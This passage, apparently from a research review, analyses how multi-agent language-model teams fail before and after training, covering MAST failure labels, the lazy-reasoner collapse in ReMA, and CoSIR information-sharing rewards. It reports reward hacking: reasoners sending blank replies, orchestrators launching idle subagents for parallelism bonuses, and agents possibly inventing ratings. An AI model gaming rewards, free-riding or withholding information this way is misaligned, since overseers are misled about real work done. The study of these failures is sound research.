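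| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | It guesses which of two servers the user means |
| Only an agent with a partner | 2.4 Information withholding | The log reader finds a memory error and does not tell the planner |
| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | The log reader reports the error and the planner disregards it |

This grouping differs in one respect from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, which attributes step repetition and loss of history to a process that several agents share. Sebin and colleagues found both in a single agent. It lost its history in 24% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B and repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs with Kimi-K2, although some repetition is sensible in this work, such as checking again whether a service has stabilised.

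The failure modes that need a partner are rare in MAST's data. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues report each mode's share of all the failures they found in team conversations. The nine modes in the first group account for about 84%, information withholding for 1.66%, and ignored input for 0.17%. The most common mode within inter-agent misalignment is reasoning-action mismatch, which a lone agent can commit.

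However, withholding or ignoring information may be more common than these small shares, because it is hard to detect. To recognise withholding, a judge must work out what one agent knew and whether another needed it. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, a partner ignored it or the system lost part of the conversation. The main type of failure also depends on the task, and on HiddenBench it was failure to share facts.

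Individual ability can also affect failures that only occur between agents. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervisor tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but tries the email address anyway and reports only that the login failed. The supervisor doesn't ask why. This counts as information withholding, but a more capable phone agent might have noticed the problem before trying to log in.

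### Training one coding agent by itself

The best evidence for the second premise comes from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). The three work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks, and it worked on them alone. In 1,000 of them it had to change an existing program, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specified result in a command-line environment. The model couldn't see the tests of the requested behaviour.

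The reward combines those tests with others that check whether existing features still work:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all existing-behaviour tests pass}] \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

F_j is the result of check j on the requested behaviour, and N_F is the number of such checks. The bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks and breaks nothing gets a reward of 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature gets 0. The reward thus favours agents that meet the whole specification and check their work.

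After training, the model scored higher on all six external benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The confidence intervals for three of the gains include zero. One of these is the 20-point gain, where the model solved five of 20 tasks instead of one. The improvement across all six benchmarks taken together is statistically significant.

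Mehta and colleagues also compared how the original and trained models worked on the same tasks. Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In the pairs they read, they found four recurring faults, which closely match MAST modes.

The original model dropped requirements. One task listed 20, and the eighteenth was that two functions be part of a particular object. The model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere, and failed 16 of 137 tests, all of which the trained model passed. The original model also broke things it should have preserved. When asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components, and in its final review it judged the deletion harmless. Under MAST, both cases would count as disobeying the task specification, and the mistaken review would count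 as incorrect verification.

The remaining faults concern checking. On one task, the code had to accept both named and unnamed functions, but the original model's verification was incomplete because it tested only unnamed ones, which its code already handled. On another, it wrongly treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional and then checked its program against data built on the same assumption. The trained model independently checked its program against a two-dimensional solution that it could work out exactly, and found an error before submitting it.

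The trained model also needed fewer steps. The median fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. This is consistent with less repetition, though Mehta and colleagues did not count repeated steps.

A team built from the trained model would probably receive fewer labels for broken requirements and faulty checks, even though the model never practised with a partner. Mehta and colleagues didn't test this, because they ran the model only alone. They also concentrated on tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had solved, where the trained model must have avoided whatever caused the original failure. It still failed 64 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, and the study doesn't report how often the four faults occurred across all runs. There is therefore strong evidence that solo training raised scores, but weaker evidence that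 it reduced particular kinds of failure.

### Correct answers without the intended teamwork

If individual ability can make up for poor teamwork, some teams should answer correctly even when their cooperation breaks down. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) looked for such cases in teams whose organisation was designed by a program.

So and colleagues studied two design methods. AgentDropout starts with a team whose roles another method has chosen and in which most agents can exchange messages, then removes the least useful agents and links. AFlow starts with a bare prompt and adds steps that improve the score. Neither method changes the model's weights, so both produce prompted teams. The main experiments used GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, and covered six domains: law, detective puzzles, questions that require several documents, science, mathematics and commonsense.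 The researchers designed teams for each domain with 60 or 100 examples and then tested them in all six.

Some teams did well in domains that their roles did not fit. AgentDropout's legal team, with agents for extracting legal text and choosing between court holdings, scored 41.8% on science, slightly more than the 38.9% of the team designed for science. When asked for the efficiency of a heat engine, the agent for extracting legal text tried to do the physics. In another case, an agent assigned to check an answer ignored the previous agent's work and solved the problem again. So and colleagues call high accuracy combined with poor collaboration "illusory coordination".

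A simpler example is AFlow's workflow for legal questions, which has a single prompt, "Solve it." AFlow's legal workflows scored 40.8% on science and 66.4% on mathematics, while the AgentDropout teams designed for those domains scored 38.9% and 63.8%. On questions that require several documents, however, the legal workflows scored 47.6% and the specialised AgentDropout team scored 58.4%. These comparisons are rough because So and colleagues ran each design method three times and may have obtained different workflows.

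So and colleagues had a judge model assign one or more MAST failure labels to each of 100 conversation logs from teams working outside their own domain. Six failure types that they link to roles or connections made up 59.1% of the failures. These types include step repetition, which a lone agent can also commit, so the share of failures that required a partner may be lower. The figure also has no matching count for teams working in their own domain.

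### Two measures of collaboration

So and colleagues then built two numerical measures. Both use a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so a program can compute how similar two texts are. The similarity, written cos, is 1 for texts the model treats as identical in meaning and lower for less similar ones.

Role Alignment measures whether an agent's output fits its role and differs from what the other agents write. For agent i, with role prompt p_i and output y_i, it is

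$$R_i = \cos(p_i, y_i)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\cos(y_i, y_j)\right)$$

where n is the number of agents. If the output has a similarity of 0.6 to the role prompt and an average of 0.8 to the other agents' outputs, the score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the average similarity to the others is only 0.3, the score rises to 0.42.

Connection Significance is meant to measure whether an agent's incoming messages influence it and help it. Each message x_ℓ gets a weight that depends on how similar it is to the agent's output, compared with the other messages, the role prompt and the question q:

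$$\alpha_{i,\ell} = \frac{e^{\cos(x_\ell,\, y_i)}}{\sum_{z} e^{\cos(z,\, y_i)}}, \qquad O_i = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{i,\ell}\, s_{i,\ell}$$

The lower sum runs over every incoming message, the role prompt and the question. A judge model sets s to +1 if the message could be useful for the agent's role and to −1 otherwise. Suppose an agent receives two useful messages, and its output is equally similar to both messages, its role prompt and the question. Each weight is then 1/4, and the score is 0.5.

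Neither Role Alignment nor Connection Significance predicted accuracy. Across the six domains, the correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.096 to 0.113 for Role Alignment and from −0.081 to 0.123 for Connection Significance. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy. So and colleagues conclude that a correct answer is weak evidence that the team worked as intended.

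The same correlations would appear if the measures captured teamwork poorly, and there are reasons to think they do. One agent on the legal team only has to write the number of the chosen option. If it writes "(3)", it has followed its role perfectly, but it will score low on Role Alignment because its output has little in common with its role prompt. A legal agent that usefully checks a physics calculation will also score low because the subject has changed.

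Connection Significance has a different weakness, which is that the judge sees the message but not what the receiving agent did with it. Suppose the agent with two useful messages from the earlier example produces an output with a similarity of only 0.2 to each message but 0.8 to its role prompt and the question. The score falls only from 0.5 to about 0.35, although the agent may have ignored both messages.

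### Replacing a team's roles or connections

So and colleagues also ran two ablations on AgentDropout's teams. In one, they kept the roles designed for the test domain and took the connections from teams for other domains. In the other, they kept the connections and replaced the roles.

| Test domain | Matching team (%) | Connections replaced (%) | Roles replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5 | 62.9 | 48.3 |
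| Detective puzzles | 47.9 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| Several documents | 58.4 | 53.0 | 48.4 |
| Science | 38.9 | 38.7 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.8 | 61.3 | 51.6 |
| Commonsense | 72.5 | 71.0 | 53.9 |

Replacing the roles lowered performance by 13.0 points on average, with losses from about 9 to 19 points, while replacing the connections lowered it by 1.2 points on average. Team organisation therefore mattered even though every agent ran on the same model, which is evidence that a capable model will not perform equally well in every team.

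Part of the loss may come from the format of the answers. The team designed for commonsense questions, which call for "true" or "false", gave those answers even to multiple-choice questions, and it scored 0.6% on legal questions. Teams designed for the other four non-legal domains averaged about 60% on the legal questions, only three points below the legal team. Including the commonsense team lowers the average to 48.2%, almost the same as the score in the ablation that replaced the roles. Much of the loss on legal questions may therefore come from the commonsense team's unsuitable instructions.

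The connections mattered most for questions that require several documents, where replacing them lowered performance by 5.4 points. The correlation between accuracy and Connection Significance was also strongest on these questions. Agents must combine separate pieces of evidence to answer them, so it makes sense that the flow of messages would matter more.

### How far the argument reaches

The results from So and colleagues support the conclusion that a good score does not prove good teamwork. They can't show what produced the gains in trained teams, because none of the teams they studied had its weights updated.

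There is mixed evidence for the bolder claim that most gains are individual. Park and colleagues' debaters improved without getting better at mathematics on their own, but in SWIRL, separate training achieved nearly half of the gain from alternating training.

*MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation of agent teams, found that patterns of failure depended on both the underlying model and how the team interpreted and passed on partial results. A change in the failure labels after training could therefore reflect a stronger model, a model better suited to the team's design, or both. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparisons that control for individual ability, such as best-of-N.

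## The case that training creates coordination failures of its own

The first two views give different reasons why training improves teams, but a third view is that rewarding a team for its final answer can make its members cooperate worse. A shared reward doesn't distinguish between the agents' contributions, so one agent can stop contributing while the score stays the same, and a developer who watches only the score will not notice.

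Coordination failures caused by training are older than teams of language models. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report on the difficulties of training several agents at once, describes a "lazy-agent problem", citing a 2017 paper by Sunehag and colleagues. Once one agent has learned something useful, its partner's experiments may disrupt that agent and lower the shared reward, so the partner can learn to do nothing.

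### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to solve mathematics problems together. A planner, which they call the meta-thinking agent, decides what to do next and reviews progress. A reasoner carries out the steps and writes the final answer. In the multi-turn version, the two alternate until the planner ends the conversation. They share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. Training uses a form of GRPO that gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage, based on the final answer.

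Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the trained reasoner often contributed almost nothing. It left its replies blank, or copied or summarised what the planner had just written. (This group's first author is not the Zhang who surveyed orchestration traces.)

One problem asks for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The word has seven letters, including two Es and two Ls, so the answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The ReMA planner did the whole calculation itself but accounted only for the repeated L, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent an empty reply. The planner then ended the conversation, and the reasoner submitted 2,520. A pair trained with the researchers' method, Dr. MAMR (Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right), divided the work. The planner prompted the reasoner to identify the repeated letters, and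 the reasoner found both pairs and got the right answer.

### Measuring influence by hiding a message

To test whether this was a general pattern, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent's messages affected the next message. When a language model writes a word, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each earlier word. They switched off attention to one message throughout the network and recorded how the model's predictions for the following message changed.

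They measured the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here p(w) is the probability of word w when the message is in the model's context, and q(w) is its probability when the message is hidden. Suppose the planner's next word is "check" with probability 80% and "finish" with probability 20%. If hiding the reasoner's reply changes these to 50% each, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero. A reply that only copies the planner will score low, because the original is still in the context.

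Before ReMA training, the planner's and the reasoner's messages both had substantial influence. During training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell steadily towards zero, while the planner's grew. Zhang and colleagues also added instructions telling the reasoner never to send a blank reply and the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner. These instructions narrowed the gap, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

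The measurements are good evidence that the reasoner stopped affecting the conversation, but they don't show how much the team lost as a result, because influence is not the same as usefulness. A false claim can change everything that follows, and a careful check may change very little if it confirms the planner's answer.

### What happened to the scores

The loss should show up in accuracy. These are the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

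| Set-up | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| After ReMA training | 74.4 |
| ReMA with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 78.4 |

The main results in the same paper list 78.6 for Dr. MAMR. The drop after ReMA training is three problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The score held roughly steady while the reasoner's influence fell sharply, which fits the third view. The evidence that laziness made the team less accurate is weaker.

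The source of the first two scores is also unclear. All seven benchmark scores that Zhang and colleagues list for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model match, to the second decimal place, scores that Wan and colleagues had published for a single model reasoning step by step. Four of the seven ReMA scores, including the 74.4, match those of a version of ReMA in which the planner and the reasoner each write only once. If Zhang and colleagues reused these figures, the comparison is between a single model and a pair that could not cut its conversations short.

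The two papers also differ on whether ReMA does worse than a single trained agent. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 52.0% for ReMA across the seven benchmarks and 55.1% for a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO. Wan and colleagues report averages of 53.1% for ReMA and 50.5% for their single agent. The two single agents learned from different problems with different algorithms, so whether ReMA appears worse depends on which one is the baseline.

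The more serious damage came later in training. The reward of the 7-billion-parameter ReMA team fell to zero after about 150 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter team collapsed after only 20. Dr. MAMR teams stayed stable in both cases. Wan and colleagues had already seen similar collapses under some limits on the number and length of turns, with agents either repeating themselves at great length or sending empty replies after a few turns. With better settings, their multi-turn training raised average test accuracy by about 5%, so collapse is a risk of this kind of training but not inevitable.

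### How dividing by the number of turns favours short conversations

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to one term in the training objective. Without any correction, a conversation with many turns would contribute more to an update than one with few. ReMA therefore divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, T. If Z is the contribution that turn t would make without this division, its actual contribution is

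$$g_t = \frac{1}{T}\,Z_t$$

Two conversations might begin with the same message from the planner and both end with the right answer, so each has an advantage of +1. In one, the reasoner sends a blank reply, the planner does the calculation, and the conversation ends after two turns. In the other, the reasoner does its share and the agents check the result, which takes four turns. For simplicity, every turn in this example has a Z of the same size.

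| Conversation | Turns | Update for the reasoner's first reply | Total over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank first reply | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Working first reply | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The division makes the totals equal, as intended. But the conversations diverge at the reasoner's first reply, where the blank reply receives an update twice as large as the useful one. Over many problems, this can teach the reasoner to write blank replies.

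The theorem in the paper states the general condition. Let κ be the size of Z at the shared turn in the long conversation, divided by its size in the short one. Then

$$\frac{\lVert g_t^{short}\rVert}{\lVert g_t^{long}\rVert} = \frac{T_{long}}{T_{short}} \cdot \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

The short conversation gets the larger update whenever κ is less than T_long/T_short. In the example, T_long/T_short is 2, so the useful reply would need a Z more than twice as large to get the larger update.

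Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns the size of an update, and the sign of the advantage determines its direction. If both conversations fail, each with an advantage of −1, the blank reply receives −1/2 and the working reply receives −1/4. The theorem therefore implies that the shorter failed conversation is penalised more, although Zhang and colleagues write that it is penalised less.

The bias favours laziness only when lazy conversations often succeed, as they might on problems that the planner can solve alone. If blank replies lead to as many failures as successes, with advantages of −1 and +1, their updates cancel out. Suppose a group contains one successful two-turn conversation with a blank reply, one successful four-turn conversation with careful work, and two failed four-turn conversations with careless work. The blank reply receives +1/2 and the careful reply +1/4, although both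 conversations succeeded.

In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies averaged fewer turns than the others, which directly supports part of this account. The turn counts don't show whether those conversations succeeded often enough for the bias to reward them.

Laziness can also arise in other ways. In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the planner had to choose between breaking a problem into parts, rewriting it in a simpler form, and offering no plan. A 1-billion-parameter planner soon settled on offering no plan, which was the easiest way to avoid penalties for bad formatting. An 8-billion-parameter planner varied its choice with the difficulty of the problem. Each agent wrote only once, so the number of turns could not have caused the smaller planner's laziness. Agents can also fall silent when each is rewarded individually, so a shared reward is not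 necessary.

### Three remedies

Dr. MAMR makes three changes to ReMA. First, it stops dividing by the number of turns, so both first replies in the example above receive an update of 1.

The second change is a reward for influence. Measuring a message's influence in a single conversation is unreliable, because the result depends on its exact wording and on what happened to follow. The training code therefore groups messages with nearly the same meaning from many conversations. It hides each one in turn, calculates how this changes the probability of the next message, and averages the results. (The printed formula subtracts in the direction that would give influential messages a lower reward. Both agents' influence rose during training, so this is probably a misprint.)

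The third change addresses a reasoner's tendency to stick to its own early mistakes, which can happen in longer conversations. Dr. MAMR lets the reasoner write a restart marker, discard its earlier replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. To score a restart, the training code hides the discarded replies and recalculates the probability of the final answer. The restart earns +1 if hiding them makes a correct answer more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases. The untrained model rarely restarted, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

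The advantage of each message combines the three signals:

$$A_{step} = \tilde{A} + 0.1\,\tilde{C} + 0.1\,\tilde{R}$$

Ã comes from the final answer, C̃ from influence and R̃ from restarts, all on a common scale. The final answer still receives most of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues then removed one change at a time. The averages in the table below are plain means of the four benchmarks.

| Version, Qwen2.5-7B (% correct) | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
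|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent + GRPO | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Dr. MAMR with division by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR without influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |

Removing the influence reward lowers the score the most, by about 6 points on average. Restoring the division by turns lowers it by about 5, and removing restarts by about 3. Either of the first two alone is enough to put the team behind the single agent. The differences on AIME and AMC come from only a few problems, but the direction is the same on all four benchmarks.

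These ablations measure accuracy, not laziness. They show that each change improved the team's accuracy, and the influence curves show that the full method kept the reasoner involved, but no result shows that any single change improved accuracy by keeping the reasoner involved. The most direct test of the theorem would be to remove only the division by the number of turns from ReMA, and none of the tested versions does this.

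Rewarding individual turns is not enough to keep training stable. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model score every turn of a ReMA conversation, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which the agents learn to earn high scores without doing the job the scores are supposed to measure.

### Subagents launched for the reward

Reward hacking takes a different form in teams with an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, launches subagents and combines their results. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces describes two failures that leave some agents idle. In free-riding, a subagent becomes a lazy agent, like ReMA's reasoner. In pseudo-parallelism, the orchestrator launches subagents that do no useful work, because training rewards it for running agents in parallel. Zhang says published work had already reported these and three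 other kinds of reward hacking in agent teams, but the survey gives no rates for them.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on its model of that name, explains how the company tried to prevent pseudo-parallelism. Training updates only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents' weights frozen. Moonshot chose this partly because the final answer is a poor guide to how well each subagent did. Freezing the weights also prevents subagents from learning to free-ride, though the orchestrator can still learn to use them badly. Its reward has three parts:

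$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{parallel} + \lambda_2\, r_{finish} + r_{perf}$$

The last part of the reward, r_perf, rewards the quality of the final result. Alone, it might lead to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. The first part therefore rewards the orchestrator for launching subagents, but this also rewards launching them for no reason. The second part rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, to encourage the orchestrator to divide the work sensibly.

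An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by launching ten subagents and telling each to reply "done". Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that only the final result counts by the end. Zhang interprets the two bonuses as temporary supports that help the orchestrator discover parallel work early on but would invite abuse if they stayed.

Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which approximate how long the team takes. For each stage of the work, the count adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

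$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{main}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{sub,i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose an orchestrator needs the founding dates of 30 companies, and each date takes one step to find. If it uses one step to launch three subagents with ten companies each, the stage takes 11 critical steps. If it launches three but gives one of them the whole list, the stage takes 31. Adding ten idle subagents to the even split leaves the count at 11, so this measure doesn't penalize them.

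In Moonshot's training runs, accuracy and parallelism rose together. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the F1 score, which combines the share of correct items found with the share of findings that are correct, from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results suggest that much of the parallel work was useful, but they don't show how often pseudo-parallelism would occur without the second bonus. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail, including ablations, for others to reproduce the method.

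The closest outside measurement comes from *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini-3-Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time compared with running the same work in sequence. Idle subagents could produce this pattern, but so could an uneven division of real work that leaves several agents waiting for one to finish. The comparison also doesn't include a version of Kimi K2.5 from before its swarm training, so it can't show that training caused the pattern.

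### What MAST would catch

MAST has no category for an agent that contributes too little or for one that the team didn't need. A judge model could sometimes place these cases in other categories.

| Behaviour | Likely MAST label |
|---|---|
| The reasoner leaves a reply blank | Disobey task specification, if its instructions require work at that turn |
| The planner does the reasoner's calculation | Disobey role specification, if its role excludes calculation |
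| The reasoner submits the planner's wrong answer unchecked | No or incomplete verification |
| The reasoner copies the planner's correct answer | Usually none |
| Subagents repeat one another's work | Step repetition |
| The orchestrator launches subagents with pointless tasks | Usually none |
| The orchestrator stops using subagents | None |

The second row shows that whether a behaviour counts as a failure can depend on the wording of the prompt. ReMA's original prompt instructs the planner to think about what to do next and to confirm the answer, but only the revised prompt forbids it to calculate. A judge could therefore pass the ELLIPSE planner's behaviour under the original prompt and mark it as a failure under the revised one.

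MAST is more likely to detect laziness that leads to a wrong answer. A pair that stops after two turns without checking its work might be labeled with premature termination and missing verification. Premature termination did increase after training with CoSIR, a method for improving information sharing. But an agent working alone can also fail in both ways, so the labels would not show that an idle partner was the cause.

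Laziness could make a trained team look better by MAST's measures, because the rates of failures between agents would fall if the agents stopped working together. An agent that sends only blanks gives its partner no messages to ignore, and an orchestrator that works alone has none to misread. Hiding each agent's messages, as Zhang and colleagues did, would distinguish this from real improvement, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

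## Failure rates by category before and after training for information sharing

Most of the evidence on trained teams so far is task scores and a few transcripts. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published rates for all 14 MAST failure modes before and after training. Their method, CoSIR (Collaboration Surprisal-based Information Rewards), rewards individual messages instead of the team's final answer. They designed it to improve information sharing, so failures between agents should become less frequent if training can fix them.

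After training for information sharing, the agents ignored each other's input less often and skipped fewer checks, but they drifted off the task slightly more often and had more trouble stopping at the right time. All of these changes were small.

### Learning to share from a rating table

In each training game, a team of two to four agents chooses among four options. Every option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent's briefing contains only some of the 20 ratings. In 45% of the games, the ratings known to all agents favour a wrong option, as the shared facts do in the evacuation task.

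A program calculates how strongly an agent's information points to the right option. It takes every complete table that has a single winner and fits the ratings the agent has seen, and finds the fraction in which each option wins. If the agent has seen no ratings, each of the four options has a probability of 1/4.

Team surprisal measures how far the whole team is from knowing the answer. With y* for the best option and P_i(y*) for its probability given what agent i knows, it is

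$$\Phi = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P_i(y^*)$$

An agent for whom the right option has a probability of 1/4 contributes two bits to this sum. At 1/2 it contributes one bit, and at certainty it contributes nothing. (The program never lets a probability fall below 0.0001, so the logarithm stays finite.)

A message's value is the total amount by which it lowers its recipients' surprisal at the right option. In Chen and colleagues' example, only Agent 1 knows that Option A has a good safety rating. Hearing this doubles the right option's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for both Agent 2 and Agent 3. Their combined surprisal falls from four bits to two, so the message is worth two bits. The training code multiplies this by 0.7, because each listener has a 30% chance of missing an ordinary message, and subtracts 0.01 to discourage repetition, giving Agent 1 a reward of 1.39.

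An agent could try to earn this reward by inventing a rating that happens to point to the right option. The code therefore rewards only correct ratings that the speaker found in its briefing or received from a teammate, and it penalizes fabricated ones. An accurately reported rating can also mislead for a while, because the best option may have one poor rating among several good ones. Sharing such a rating reduces the agent's reward by only the usual 0.01.

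The code scores a request by calculating how much a truthful reply would lower the surprisal of every agent except the one who replies. If Agent 2 asks about Option A's safety before Agent 1 mentions it, the request has a potential value of two bits. The code multiplies this value by the probability that Agent 1 will have another turn. Agent 2 gets the credit whether or not Agent 1 replies, but an agent that leaves an answerable request open receives a penalty of 0.10.

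Sharing and asking help only if the listeners use what they hear. Each agent therefore gives a private answer before its turn and again after the last round, naming its preferred option and a total for each of the four. If ŷ_i is the option that agent i chooses and c_i is the number of totals it gets right, the reward is

$$r_i = P_i(\hat{y}_i) + \frac{c_i}{4}$$

Both parts depend on the information the agent has, not on the hidden table. Suppose an agent's briefing gives Option A a total of +1, and a teammate then reports another rating of +1. The correct total is now +2, and an agent that still answers +1 loses a quarter of a point. The reward encourages agents to take in what their teammates tell them, but also to add correctly, which an agent could learn without teammates.

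At each turn the model, which plays all the agents, writes 16 messages in response to the same conversation. The code scores all of them and continues the conversation with one chosen at random. This avoids comparing messages written in different situations, which Zhao and colleagues blamed for the poor results of ordinary GRPO. The code also applies each reward to the specific words it was given for, so one message can be rewarded for a useful rating and penalized for an invented one.

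A program calculates the rewards, but it uses fixed rules and the original Qwen3-8B to find the ratings and requests in each message. Errors in finding them could reward the wrong behaviour. The training is short, with three rounds of 60 games over about 15 hours.

### Testing the agents on other tasks

Chen and colleagues separately trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-4B, then tested each model on seven tasks it had not seen in training.

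Five of the tasks divide information or responsibilities between agents. One is HiddenBench, the set of problems that includes the evacuation task. SplitQA, by Chen and colleagues, has 70 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Two agents each hold one of these paragraphs, and two others hold only irrelevant ones. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the data for a computation, such as counting words, among several agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two agents part of a puzzle that one agent could usually solve with all the information. The fifth is Einstein Puzzles, a set of logic problems.

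The remaining two tasks don't require a team of language models. MathChat pairs one model with a user proxy, which runs tools and returns feedback. BenchForm tests whether a model gives in to peer pressure, and the model answers once, without a new discussion.

Chen and colleagues measured failure rates in conversations from HiddenBench, SplitQA and MathChat. They gave the judge model, OpenAI's small gpt-5-mini, MAST's original prompt and definitions. Cemri and colleagues had checked a different judge, o1, against human labels.

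### Which failures became less common

The table shows the percentage of conversations with each failure, pooled across the three models and three tasks. A conversation counts toward a category row if it has at least one failure in that category.

| Failure mode | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *System design issues* | *88.2* | *88.3* | *+0.1* |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 5.6 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
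| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 85.1 | 85.6 | +0.5 |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 9.5 | 9.8 | +0.3 |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 18.5 | 22.4 | +3.9 |
| *Inter-agent misalignment* | *67.8* | *62.0* | *−5.8* |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 36.4 | 32.0 | −4.4 |
| **2.3 Task derailment** | 7.9 | 8.5 | +0.6 |
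| 2.4 Information withholding | 18.5 | 18.7 | +0.2 |
| **2.5 Ignored other agent's input** | 26.3 | 22.8 | −3.5 |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 42.5 | 38.8 | −3.7 |
| *Task verification* | *58.8* | *53.5* | *−5.3* |
| **3.1 Premature termination** | 6.8 | 8.8 | +2.0 |
| **3.2 No or incomplete verification** | 51.3 | 45.9 | −5.4 |
| **3.3 Incorrect verification** | 20.1 | 20.8 | +0.7 |
| Failure modes per conversation | 3.29 | 3.20 | −0.09 |

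Four rates fell, nine rose and one stayed at zero. The falls total 17.0 points and the rises 8.8, which offset about half of the improvement. Training removed about one failure label per 11 conversations.

Ignored input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, a reduction of about an eighth. This is consistent with the reward for private answers, since an agent that disregards a teammate's report gets its totals wrong. The rate fell even though the trained agents shared more facts and so gave one another more to ignore. Failure to ask for clarification also fell, as expected from training that rewards useful requests.

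Missing or incomplete verification fell the most, from 51.3% to 45.9% of conversations. CoSIR has no separate reward for checking a teammate's work, but the training requires agents to recalculate their totals as new ratings arrive, and they may have carried this habit over to other tasks. Incorrect verification rose by only 0.7 points, so most of the additional checks were probably sound, although one conversation can have both labels.

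Task derailment rose from 7.9% to 8.5%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. The reward does not specifically discourage derailment, so there was little reason to expect the rate to fall.

### Why stopping became a bigger problem

Of the two failure modes that concern stopping, premature termination rose from 6.8% to 8.8% of conversations, and unawareness of termination conditions (carrying on needlessly) rose from 18.5% to 22.4%. The category that Chen and colleagues call "verification and termination" still fell, because missing verification became less common.

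Trained agents had no chance to learn when a discussion should end. In the rating game, the environment ends the discussion after a number of rounds that the agents don't know in advance. Discussions in HiddenBench and SplitQA always last five rounds, and each of the four agents speaks once per round. A team that settles the question in the second round must keep talking for three more, which a judge could easily label as continuing needlessly. The fixed length probably also explains much of the step repetition, which affected about 85% of conversations both before and after training.

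Training may have made this problem worse by encouraging agents to share earlier. With Qwen3-8B on HiddenBench, agents stated 61.1% of their private facts in their first message before training and 69.0% after it. On SplitQA, the proportion rose by 10 points, to 51.1%. Teams that pool their facts sooner may agree sooner and spend more rounds repeating themselves, in which case some of the additional failure labels are a side effect of better sharing.

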